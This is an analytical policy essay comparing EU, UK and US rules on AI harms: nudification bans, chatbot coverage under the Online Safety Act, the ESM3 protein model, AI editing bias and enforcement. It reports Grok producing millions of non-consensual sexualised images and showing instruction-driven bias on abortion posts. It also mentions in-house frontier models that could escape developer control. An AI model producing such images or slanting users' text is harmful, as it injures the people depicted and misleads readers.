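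High-impact capabilities are whatever the best existing models can do, so regulators can recognise them only by looking back at earlier models. An annex to the Act adds criteria such as the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the model's autonomy and its number of users. Carey finds no instruction on whether a model must meet all of them or how to weigh them. The compute threshold, which by Carey's account about 25 models had passed in 2025, is easier to apply but does not indicate which harms the law is meant to prevent. Carey describes such rules as empty formulas, a phrase borrowed from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann.

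A developer can learn whether it presumably has duties by counting its training operations and comparing the total with the threshold. But the count does not show which risks to look for, and the boundary with content law depends on which risks those are.

Science may not settle where to draw the line. Carey recalls EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which legislators designed to let small fish escape so that the stock would recover. Experts later questioned the premise because removing the large fish weakened the genetic stock. Evidence about the harms of advanced AI is much less mature than fisheries science was then, so a line based on it may need frequent revision.

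Carey argues that the law leaves the gaps to be filled largely by private actors in the meantime. Developers carry out the assessments and took part in the consultations on the Code of Practice. Carey expects them to concentrate on risks that engineers can measure and to neglect those that involve disputes of principle. As evidence, Carey cites the demotion of fundamental rights in the third draft of the Code.

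The final Code weakens this evidence because it now requires developers to look for further risks. But if a developer finds that sexual deepfakes don't qualify, that finding is hard to refute because "specific" is vague.

Carey's last objection is that the Act attaches the duties on systemic risk to models, although a model harms nobody until someone builds it into a system. A chatbot is subject mainly to transparency duties, such as marking synthetic output, unless it is used for something the Act lists as high-risk. A company could therefore put a very powerful model into a product that the Act treats as almost harmless. Carey also warns that the obvious remedy, heavy duties for everyone who builds on a model, would burden small firms and could scatter responsibility among them.

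This part of the criticism is slightly overstated, because the developer must track serious incidents and mitigate risks that arise from the model's use. But it does explain why a companion chatbot's treatment of a distressed user can fall outside the Act's strictest rules. Legislators have since closed this gap for one kind of content.

### The ban on intimate imagery

In July 2026 the EU amended its AI product law to cover a content harm. The amended Article 5 prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate material of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. It followed an outcry over X's chatbot Grok, which users had used to make thousands of nude images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes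 effect* (2026).

To explain the choice, the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describe such pictures as sexual violence and say that AI systems enable this abuse at scale. They also say the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. The duty begins when a provider puts a system on the market or into service.

For providers, the text that the European Parliament and Council adopted covers two cases. In one, producing the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose, as with an app that advertises itself as a way to undress people in photographs. The other concerns systems built for something else, and it has several conditions:

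1. The system's design, training or features make the material a reasonably foreseeable outcome.
2. The outcome is reproducible, and a user can get it without significant technical modification.
3. The provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent the outcome and correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about.

All three conditions must hold. The chatbot in the case of the colleague's photograph has a general purpose, so the company's position depends on them. Since the Grok affair, a company whose product edits photographs of people could not easily call such requests unforeseeable. If the man got the picture by asking in plain words, and others could do the same, the remaining issue is the safeguards. If he had to download the model and retrain it on nude photographs, the original provider would have a good defence, because such retraining is probably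 a significant modification.

The recitals define "reasonable" and "adequate" separately. A safeguard is reasonable if it suits the particular system. It is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents the material or sufficiently reduces its likelihood. The provider must allow for foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguard. Possible measures include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking requests as they arrive, filtering the output, detecting abusive accounts and providing a notice-and-action mechanism, which legislators took from content law.

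It is unclear how often safeguards may fail under the ban. The article refers to safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recitals allow safeguards that sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A chatbot that refuses 9,990 of 10,000 requests for the material still produces ten pictures. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

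The standard will also rise over time. When a better filter becomes normal in the industry, an older one may cease to be adequate.

### Deployers, consent and the limits of the ban

The AI Act uses "deployer" to mean someone who uses a system under their own authority. A deployer has a much narrower duty than a provider and breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make the forbidden material. An advertising agency that edits holiday photographs with an unsafe system does not break the ban if the system accidentally produces a nude picture, but it would if it bypassed a safe system's safeguards to produce one.

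The man in the colleague's photograph case is probably not a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. National criminal law has to deal with him. The recitals provide for this overlap by leaving criminal prosecution open, as long as nobody receives two criminal punishments for the same conduct.

The definition of the forbidden material is also narrow. For adults, the ban covers realistic depictions, made without consent, of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. Consent must be free, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must apply to the generation itself, not just to the original photograph. The ban does not cover cartoonish images, bodies that could not exist or people whom nobody could identify. It also does not cover changes to an existing intimate picture that make it no more revealing,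 such as a new background.

The ban also doesn't apply to realistic pictures that leave the intimate parts covered. Grok users often make pictures of women in bathing suits without their consent, and the ban would still allow many of these, however humiliating. Other laws, such as those on privacy or a person's image, may still apply.

There is no consent exception for child sexual abuse material. National law can allow certain people to generate it, such as police conducting an investigation or testers who need to find out whether a system complies.

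None of the five dividing lines would have produced this ban. It places a harm from published pictures under product law, applies before anyone publishes them, and treats a student's app the same as ChatGPT. The ban is workable because its target is precise enough for a provider to know which pictures its system must not make. However, the provider often cannot tell from a photograph whether the person in it has agreed.

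Content law still has a role. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the DSA to request information from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about nudifying apps on their services. The AI Act prohibits the apps, and the DSA requires the very large services that might lead users to them to assess and reduce that risk.

### The American approach of removal

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US federal law of 2025, addresses the same harm at the point of publication. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. Platforms must give people a way to report such images and must remove the images and any copies within 48 hours of a request, according to a notice from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). If a platform misses the deadline, the person can report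 it to the agency, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains. The agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, according to Newsroom America.

While the nude picture exists only in the man's chat with the chatbot, his colleague has no post to report, so the American removal duty does not yet apply. The EU ban may already apply to the chatbot company, whether or not she learns of the picture. Once he posts it on the social network, the American law sets a fixed deadline for removing it after she reports it. The EU ban sets no such deadline because it regulates the chatbot rather than posts.

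The DSA requires a network to act quickly once it knows about an illegal picture, but Shultz and colleagues found no fixed deadline in the DSA, the General Data Protection Regulation or the 2026 amendment. They contrast this with 48-hour rules in the United States and the United Kingdom. Their main complaint is that removal comes too late in any country, because the victim has to find the picture and report it, and by then strangers have seen it. They recommend acting earlier by fully enforcing the EU ban and placing duties on app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain name registrars. They also want the ban to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

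The audit dates from October 2026, before the ban applied, so it cannot show whether banning the tools works. An offshore site that ignores removal requests may also ignore a product ban. The companies that host the site or process its payments therefore matter more than the choice between AI safety law and online content law.

Some American legislators have also tried banning the tools. Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and xAI, which developed Grok, sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. Mike Masnick, writing on the technology blog Techdirt, condemns the apps but considers the law far too broad to survive. A removal duty concerns a particular image that a victim has identified, whereas a ban on a tool can also affect lawful pictures that people make with it. The EU tries to limit that effect through its exclusions and its test of reasonable safeguards.

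### Naming other harms in the same way

The EU's ban suggests that, instead of drawing one general line, legislators can name a harm and give each company a duty at the point where it can act. For sexual deepfakes, the chatbot company builds safeguards, the app store checks what it offers, and the social network removes the post. How well this would work for the other three cases depends on whether a company can recognise the harm.

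Self-harm is only partly suitable. The AI Act already prohibits systems that use subliminal or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Abreu Advogados's (2025) index to the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices lists the exploitation of emotional dependency and psychological or physical harm among the examples. A companion chatbot that plays on a user's loneliness until he injures himself might break this rule, but one that gives a careless answer to a person in crisis probably would not, because it uses no manipulative technique. A wider ban on discussing self-harm would also do damage, since people turn to chatbots for help. Requiring a protocol for users in danger, as California's law on companion chatbots does, suits this case better than a list of forbidden answers.

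A single output may not show that someone is trying to manipulate an election. Each of the 50,000 messages could be lawful, and many could be true. The deception lies in the fake accounts and the coordination behind them. A developer may notice that one customer is ordering thousands of political messages, and a network may notice that hundreds of new accounts behave alike, but each sees only part of the operation. Both therefore need duties and a way to share what they find. Legislators would also have to define the conduct without letting an official decide which political claims are acceptable.

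Dangerous technical information is easier to name, as California's SB 53 and the EU Code both show, but harder to recognise in a single answer. Most of the facts may be harmless, and the danger comes from how much a long series of answers helps someone who could not have succeeded alone. A filter on individual answers can miss this, so evaluators have to measure how much the model helps overall.

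## Which systems fall under both laws and which under neither

The AI Act's duties on systemic risk and California's SB 53 depend mainly on training compute. The DSA's top tier depends on the type of service and its number of EU users, and the UK's Online Safety Act depends on what people can do with the service, such as share pictures with one another or search the web. A product can meet all four tests, some of them or none, and its name does not show which laws apply to it.

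Seven cases show how the tests combine. Suppose that a developer with more than $500 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and builds it into three chatbots, each with 60 million monthly users in the EU and several million in the UK. The developer keeps another model of the same size for its own engineers. The remaining cases involve smaller models:

- A standalone image generator, whose model took 5 × 10^23 operations to train. Each picture goes only to the person who asked for it, and filters block pornography.
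- An open-weight model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which learned from 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common estimate multiplies the two figures together and then by six, which gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations.
- ESM3, a biology model that designs proteins.

| Case | AI Act's systemic-risk duties | DSA's top tier | UK Online Safety Act | SB 53 |
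|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with web search | Yes, because the model is above 10^25 operations | Yes, once the Commission designates it as a search engine | Yes, as a search service | Yes, because the model is above 10^26 operations |
| Same chatbot without web search | Yes, because the model is the same | Probably not, because it searches no websites and publishes nothing | No, if users cannot share content there and it cannot make pornography | Yes |
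| Chatbot built into a social network | Yes, though managing the risks under the DSA can count as compliance | Yes, as part of a designated network or a related system | Yes for what users share, doubtful for private answers | Yes |
| Standalone image generator | No, because the model is below 10^25 | No, because it is neither a search engine nor a public platform | No, on the same conditions as the chatbot without search | No |
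| Small open-weight model | No, because it is below 10^25 | No, because a file is not a service | No, though a service that runs it may be covered | No |
| Frontier model used only in-house | Probably not, while its use stays purely internal | No, because it has no public users | No, for the same reason | Yes, including for risks from internal use |
| ESM3 | Probably not, because it does not generate human language | No | No | No, because it is below 10^26 |

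Both kinds of law apply to the chatbot with web search and the one in the social network. The image generator, the open-weight model and ESM3 fall under none of the four regimes, but other laws still apply to them. The EU's ban on intimate imagery, for example, covers image generators of any size. None of the seven cases falls under content law alone, but the chatbot with web search would if it ran on the 8-billion-parameter model, because the DSA and the Online Safety Act would still apply and the two safety laws would not.

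Removing web search takes the chatbot out of both content laws, even though a distressed user might get the same answer from either version. In the EU, the argument that chat is a "related system" of search does not apply, because this chatbot has no designated search function.

The in-house model is the hardest case under the AI Act. Recital 97's exemption for purely internal use clearly covers a model that sorts its developer's invoices. If engineers use the model to write most of the code for a commercial chatbot, a regulator could argue that it has become essential to a product and is no longer exempt. This question doesn't arise under California's law, because a developer's duties can begin when it starts training a model.

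### How a chatbot comes under the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act has no general size threshold like the DSA's 45 million users. A discussion forum with 200 members can fall within it, and so can a small chatbot. Ofcom explained how the Act applies to chatbots in November 2024, after an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot died and users of another service made chatbot "clones" of dead children. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) describes four ways in which a service can come under the Act:

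- Users can share the chatbot's text, pictures or videos with other users, or several people can talk to it in a group. This makes it a user-to-user service.
- Users can create their own chatbots and offer them to others. This is also a user-to-user service, and whatever those chatbots generate counts as user-generated content.
- The tool searches more than one website or database, which makes it a search service.
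- The tool can generate pornographic material. The provider must then use highly effective age checks to keep children away from it.

The British definition of search is wider than the EU's, which requires a service to search "in principle, all websites". A chatbot that looks up answers in three medical databases is a search service in the UK but probably not in the EU.

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) states that a chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact with the chatbot but not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornographic content. This gap exists because Parliament wrote duties for companies that carry users' content or help people find websites, and a one-to-one chatbot that answers from its model does neither.

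If a man uploads a colleague's photograph to a chatbot that can produce nude pictures, the condition about pornography does little to protect the colleague. The provider has to check the man's age, but he is an adult, so he passes and gets the picture. The duties to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content apply to user-to-user and search services, and a private picture generator is neither.

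Once a user posts an AI-generated picture on a social network, the network has to treat it like any other user's post. Ofcom says it makes no difference whether a person or a machine made the content, or where it was made. It is less certain whether the Online Safety Act covers the private answers of a chatbot inside the network. *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, questions whether the output of a chatbot that the company itself controls is regulated content at all. The Act may therefore apply to a network without covering everything its chatbot writes.

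In November 2025 the chair of the Commons science and technology committee complained that ministers and Ofcom had given conflicting evidence on whether the Online Safety Act covered generative AI (Westminster Brief, *Online Safety*). A month later Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, invited lawmakers to point out gaps in the Act's treatment of chatbots (Hersey, 2025, *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act's gaps*).

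Grok, for example, was available both on X and in a standalone app provided by xAI. Ofcom was already investigating X over sexualised images, but in early February 2026 it decided against investigating xAI, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. Within the month, the UK government promised to close the "loophole" and make all chatbot providers follow the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content.

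### The power to close the gap

Ministers sought a power to extend the Online Safety Act by regulations, instead of writing new chatbot duties directly into a statute. They added a clause granting it to a criminal justice bill already before Parliament, which became the Crime and Policing Act at the end of April 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* describes the clause, now section 216A of the Online Safety Act, as allowing ministers to amend any provision of that Act in relation to illegal AI-generated content.

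This is a broad power, since it would let ministers rewrite an Act of Parliament without a new Act. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) defends it on the grounds that the government did not yet know which duties would work for chatbots and did not want to wait for another suitable bill once it did. But ministers may use the power only to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services in "priority offences", a list of serious crimes that includes terrorism and child sexual abuse. The new duties must correspond to or be similar to those already in the Act, and Parliament must approve the regulations.

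According to the UK government, the regulations may cover a service based abroad if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its illegal output poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

### The consultation of December 2026

The government's consultation on using this power runs from 8 December 2026 to 26 January 2027, and ministers plan to put regulations before Parliament later in 2027, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The government has already decided to close the gap and is consulting on how to do it. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports a proposal for a new category of AI services under Ofcom's supervision.

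Besides chatbots, the department asks for views on image, video and audio generators, and on tools that act on a user's behalf. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) also lists code generators among the services that now fall outside the law, and mentions plans for targeted exemptions. The illegal material includes child sexual abuse images, intimate images made without consent, fraud, terrorist content and encouragement of suicide or self-harm. Providers would have to assess the risk that their service produces such material and take steps to reduce that risk. Ofcom could fine those that do not, up to the Act's existing limits.

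Under such rules, the company whose chatbot the man used would have duties concerning the nude picture before he posted it. In the table, the British entries for the chatbot without search and the image generator would probably change to "yes". The open-weight file would still not be a service, though a company that offered it to the public through a website could be covered. The in-house model would still not be covered, because the public does not use it.

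A standalone chatbot would still have narrower duties than a social network or search engine. Those services must also protect children from some lawful material, such as posts that promote eating disorders (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*, House of Commons Library briefing), while Section 216A concerns only illegal content and crime. The government plans separate restrictions for under-18s, including compulsory breaks and a ban on sexual conversations with chatbots, according to The News International.

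The gap affects children in particular, because they are more likely than adults to use chatbots. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) puts the adult figure at two thirds. These figures don't show how many children use an unregulated service, since the Act already covers the large chatbots that search the web.

### Why the general AI bill is waiting

Ministers already have the power to make the chatbot regulations without a general AI bill, so the government can act on illegal content while it postpones a decision on frontier models. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told another committee that common international principles should come first, and the government has set no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises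 international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

On 6 December, two days before the consultation opened, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and said that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law on frontier AI. He also opposed making independent tests before release a legal duty. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, also reports that officials fear the UK's AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. The Labour MP Liam Byrne answered that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

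The argument about access is hard to reconcile with the plan for chatbots, which would expose the same American companies to fines of up to ten per cent of revenue. But a company with millions of British users would lose their business by leaving. The institute's early access depends more on goodwill, which a developer could withdraw while keeping its chatbot open to the public.

The UK may still introduce some safety duties by a third route, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government proposed a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Burnham has conceded that the bill does not fully deal with AI's wider challenges. For now, the UK is extending its content law to more AI services and has no equivalent of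 SB 53 or the AI Act's duties for models.

### ESM3 and the requirement to generate language

The EU has a law for dangerous models, but a model can be too specialised to fall under it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, which works with three properties of proteins: amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function. A user supplies what is known about a protein, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to design vaccines and treatments. The worry is that an attacker could also use it to design a pathogen that is more harmful or evades a vaccine.

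ESM3 comes in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download a version of the smallest. The developer offers the two larger ones only through its own servers, where it can filter requests.

Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They find that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. A tool that helps with several steps can make an attack much more likely to succeed, even if it makes none of them trivial. Suppose each of the seven steps independently has a 50 per cent chance of success. The whole attack then succeeds about once in 128 attempts. If a tool raises the chance to 80 per cent for four steps, the attack succeeds about once in 20.

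Those probabilities are only illustrative, and ESM3's real effect is unknown. The researchers judged the ratings from the model's documentation, without laboratory measurements. They also cite Peppin and co-authors, who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

The legal analysis does not depend on settling that dispute. Under the AI Act, a model must count as general-purpose before it can count as one with systemic risk. Qureshi and colleagues go through the tests in turn:

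1. **Use in many products.** ESM3 passes, because other software can use its predictions to screen mutations or rank candidate proteins.
2. **Significant generality.** The Act does not say whether a wide range of tasks within one science is enough. Recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as general, which favours ESM3. Recital 99 gives text, audio, images and video as examples, which suggests that legislators were thinking of something broader.
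3. **The Commission's guidelines.** ESM3 generates proteins, so it does not fit the Commission's rule of thumb, which requires a model to generate language, or pictures or video from text. The guidelines also list models of "physical systems" among those outside the definition.
4. **Systemic risk.** ESM3 is below 10^25 operations, so the Commission would have to designate it. The Act's criteria for doing so even mention biological sequences as a type of input and output.

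The Act allows the Commission to consider biological sequences when it designates a model, but the guidelines exclude most models that work with such sequences before designation is considered. Companies will probably follow the guidelines when they plan their compliance, even though the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines may also exclude other biology models, such as AlphaFold and RFdiffusion.

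One figure in the analysis appears to be wrong, and it affects the remedy. Qureshi and colleagues give the smallest version's training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 operations, about ten times the Commission's threshold of 10^23 for a general-purpose model. The usual estimate, with 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report, gives:

6 × 1.4 × 10^9 × 771 × 10^9 ≈ 6.5 × 10^21

That is roughly one fifteenth of the threshold. The published figure probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. If so, the version anyone can download fails both the compute test and the language test. One of the remedies the researchers propose is deleting the language requirement from the guidelines. That would help cover the largest version but might leave out the downloadable one, whose use nobody can supervise.

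The researchers would prefer the Commission to designate ESM3 under a broad reading of the Act and then revise the guidelines. They also suggest amending the Act so that a model can have systemic risk without being general-purpose. An amendment would be slower but more reliable, since no one would have to argue that a protein model is general-purpose. Another option is to add biology models to the EU's export controls, which would restrict transfers out of the EU but do little about misuse within it.

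SB 53 has a similar blind spot, since even 1.07 × 10^24 operations is only about a hundredth of its threshold.

### Lawful bias in edited posts

A law can also clearly apply to a service without clearly addressing the harm involved. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when AI edits or explains the posts people write to each other. They gave human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy, to nine language models from five families. They told the models to draft a post from an argument or improve an existing one, keeping the writer's voice and meaning.

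The researchers used five classifiers to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), then compared the scores before and after editing. All the models shifted opinions in a consistent direction on at least some topics. When asked to improve posts, Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) shifted them in favour of every topic except atheism. The direction did not always match what a model wrote when asked for its own view. The models gave favourable opinions of atheism, for example, but tended to edit posts against it, so a test that only asks a model for its opinions could miss the bias.

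A slight change to one post hardly matters, but people respond to the posts they read. The researchers extended a standard mathematical model in which each person's opinion is a weighted average of their original view and the views they see around them. In the simplest version, every post goes through the same AI, everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced. The eventual change in average opinion is then the change from a single round of editing multiplied by

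(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Here λ is the weight that people keep on their original view, and m is the share of a writer's opinion that survives the edit, with the rest coming from the position the AI pulls toward. Suppose λ is 0.2, m is 0.9, the average opinion starts at 0.40 and the AI pulls toward 0.80. One round of editing moves the average by 0.1 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.04. The multiplier is 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.9, so the average eventually rises by about 0.11, to 0.51, and the population goes from leaning slightly against the topic to leaning slightly in favour.

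The researchers also ran simulations on real networks, including one with about 80,000 Twitter users and 1.7 million connections. When 60 per cent of users let Gemma edit their posts on abortion, the long-run change in opinion was as much as 8.9 times the initial bias. The opinions were simulated, though, and nobody has yet measured such an effect among real users of a platform.

In a separate experiment, Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced X's "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok adds context to a user's post, using X's published instructions. They tested it on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Five runs, each with three statements per post, gave 1,170 statements, which another AI model classified. For pro-choice posts, 35 per cent of Grok's statements supported the post and 10 per cent opposed it. For pro-life posts, a majority of the statements were supportive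 and 4 per cent were opposed. After statistical adjustment, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95 per cent interval from 9 to 38 points.

The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. When they removed the guideline telling Grok to "challeng[e] mainstream narratives", the bias was no longer statistically significant. This is stronger evidence about the cause than the overall percentages, because only the instructions changed. But the posts dated from 2016 and concerned a single topic, so the result may not hold for other subjects.

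Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that such bias is probably lawful in the EU:

| Rule | Why it may not apply |
|---|---|
| AI Act's documentation duties for general-purpose models | It is unclear whether developers must test for this kind of bias or disclose it |
| AI Act's systemic-risk duties | A slanted edit is unlikely to count as a systemic risk |
| AI Act's high-risk rules on elections | They cover systems intended to influence votes, and a writing aid has another purpose |
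| AI Act's disclosure rule for generated text | It covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, with an exception for human editorial control |
| DSA's risk assessments | Nobody has shown that the edits harm rights or civic discourse, and a slanted text need not be false |

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although the paper calls the Act "not yet in force". The paper is also somewhat too pessimistic about the DSA. X is a designated platform, and Article 34 requires it to assess "foreseeable" as well as actual negative effects on civic discourse, so it does not need to wait for proof of harm. Those effects can count even if no statement is false. The DSA also suits the Grok result better than the AI Act's model duties do, because the bias came from the platform's instructions and could disappear without any change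 to the model.

It is much less certain that X would have to correct the bias. The British consultation would not help, because a slanted explanation of an abortion post is neither illegal content nor a crime.

### Gaps that legislators intended

Defenders of the present rules can argue that a good law leaves some gaps. Thresholds spare small firms the cost of assessments designed for large ones, and let regulators focus on where the most people are at risk. Under the UK's new power, ministers may exempt types of AI service or set threshold conditions to keep the rules "targeted and proportionate". Lorna Woods, an academic who helped develop the ideas behind the Online Safety Act, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry *The Online Safety Act* (2026) that the Act concerns one segment of the market and could never have been a "silver bullet".

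The reply is convincing for the small open-weight model. Thousands of people adapt and republish such models, often without pay. Requiring each of them to run a full systemic-risk assessment would take up a regulator's time and probably do little to improve safety. Where a harm is just as bad at small scale, legislators can add a specific rule, as the EU did for intimate imagery.

Britain's Online Safety Act covers a tiny forum but can miss a one-to-one chatbot with millions of users, so the gap is not there to spare small firms. The UK government attributes it to "certain technicalities" in how the services work. Companies can also avoid the law easily when it has this kind of gap, because a companion app can stay outside the Act by leaving out group chat and web search. To stay below a threshold based on users or computing power, a company would usually have to give up much more.

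ESM3 is harder to judge. Legislators clearly meant to leave out narrow models, and strict duties on every protein model could burden university laboratories that do useful medical research. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, because a small specialised model may be able to do something that a larger general one cannot. A threshold based on what a biology model can do would spare most laboratories and still cover the few models that would significantly help an attacker, although someone would have to develop and run tests for those capabilities.

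The usual reasons for an exemption are weak for the in-house frontier model. Its developer is large, and a regulator would have only a few such companies to supervise. Exempting internal use makes sense for a model that sorts invoices, because its mistakes stay largely within the company. The case is much weaker for a model that could escape its developer's control or be stolen, since either event could harm people who have never used it.

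## Who enforces, and how fast

A company that offers a chatbot in the EU may answer to the European Commission's AI Office or to an authority in a member state. Since August 2026, which one it answers to has depended mainly on who developed the model. The Commission alone enforces the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. For systems built on those models, the EU's amending regulation of July 2026 divides enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), and the Commission's enforcement powers over model providers began on 2 August.

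### What the AI Office supervises

The amended Article 75 makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two groups of AI systems:

- systems based on a general-purpose model that the same company, or another company in its group, developed;
- systems that are themselves a very large online platform or search engine under the DSA, or that a company has integrated into one.

National authorities remain in charge of four kinds of systems in the first group: systems related to products under EU product legislation, such as medical devices; systems for critical infrastructure; certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide; and systems for the administration of justice. These exceptions do not apply to the second group.

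| System | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | AI Office, because OpenAI develops the model and the chatbot, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a search engine |
| Grok inside X | AI Office, because it is part of a designated platform |
| Grok's separate app | AI Office, because xAI develops the model and the app |
| A start-up's companion chatbot on a licensed model | National authority |
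| A medical device that runs on its maker's own general-purpose model | National authority |

The AI Office's exclusive role covers the providers of these systems, and covers deployers only if they are also the provider or part of the same group. So if an advertising agency uses Grok to make a forbidden picture, a national authority deals with the agency and the AI Office deals with xAI.

A national authority that suspects a breach by a company the AI Office supervises can send the office a reasoned request to look into it. The AI Office must reply within four months, either announcing that it will use its powers or explaining why not. It has no deadline for finishing the investigation.

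It can order a company to give access to its AI system, explain how the system works and preserve data. Its inspectors can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can accept binding promises from the company instead of completing the case. If it finds a breach, it can order changes, impose fines and take the system off the market. It must first give the company its preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can review its decisions.

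The regulation also requires "adequate resources" for this work, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it doesn't guarantee any particular number of staff. The AI Office can recover the costs of a case from a company that has broken the rules, but it must first find the staff to run the case.

### The "first point of entry"

An AI system inside a very large platform comes under both laws, and the Commission enforces both against its provider. Recital 32 of the amending regulation describes how the two procedures should fit together. The "first point of entry" for assessing such a system is the company's risk assessment, risk mitigation measures and independent audit under the DSA. Commission staff examining these may ask the AI Office what an AI Act assessment found or whether one of the Act's prohibitions applies. The AI Office can still investigate and punish breaches of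 the AI Act afterwards.

Only part of this arrangement is in the regulation's articles, which bind companies and authorities. The rest is in the recital, which is not binding.

| Rule | Where it stands | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Office's exclusive competence and its exceptions | Article 75(1) | Yes |
| The four-month limit for replying to a national authority | Article 75(2a) | Yes |
| Information the AI Office collects under its system powers serves only the AI Act | Article 75a(8) | Yes |
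| DSA assessment, mitigation and audit come first | Recital 32 | No |
| DSA staff may ask for the AI Office's opinion | Recital 32 | No |
| Information gathered under one law serves the other only if the company agrees | Recital 32 | No |

The order of events is therefore less strict than the phrase "first point of entry" suggests. Article 75a requires the AI Office to have "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach before it opens an investigation, and it does not require the office to wait for a DSA audit. A company could cite the recital to argue that the AI Office moved too early, but the article offers little support for that argument.

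The binding rule on the use of information is stricter than the recital. Article 75a(8) limits the use of information the AI Office collects to the purposes of the AI Act and has no exception for consent, while the recital allows wider use if the company agrees. The amended articles on the AI Office's powers contain no matching rule for information passed from a DSA case to the AI Office, so only the recital covers it.

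Suppose AI Office inspectors obtain test results showing that a chatbot's filter lets through one nude picture in fifty, while their colleagues are investigating the same company under the DSA for failing to reduce that risk. The company can keep the results out of the DSA case by withholding its agreement, and it has good reason to if they would help prove a second breach. The DSA team can demand the results under its own powers, but it must first know they exist and then spend time getting them again. It may also ask for the AI Office's opinion on whether the company broke a prohibition, but it isn't free to use the evidence behind that opinion.

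There is a good reason for the limit. A company hands over documents under threat of a fine, and the AI Office must tell it the legal basis and purpose of each request. That notice would mean little if any other department could then use the documents for something else. Companies may also agree to sharing when answering one set of questions is less trouble than answering two. But because sharing depends on the agreement of the company under suspicion, it is most likely to happen when the information does that company no harm.

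### Eleven days of images

The most important test of the two laws began before any of these new arrangements existed. In late December 2025 Elon Musk announced that X users could have the chatbot Grok edit any image on the network with one click. Use of the feature rose sharply on 29 December, and many users asked for pictures of real women in very little clothing.

The most widely quoted figures come from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. The group randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok's image feature produced in the 11 days to the end of 8 January. It used an AI classifier to find photorealistic sexualised images of people. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are correct with the share of relevant images found, was 95 per cent. It flagged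 12,995 images, or 65 per cent of the sample. At that rate, Grok produced about 3 million such images in total, or 190 a minute.

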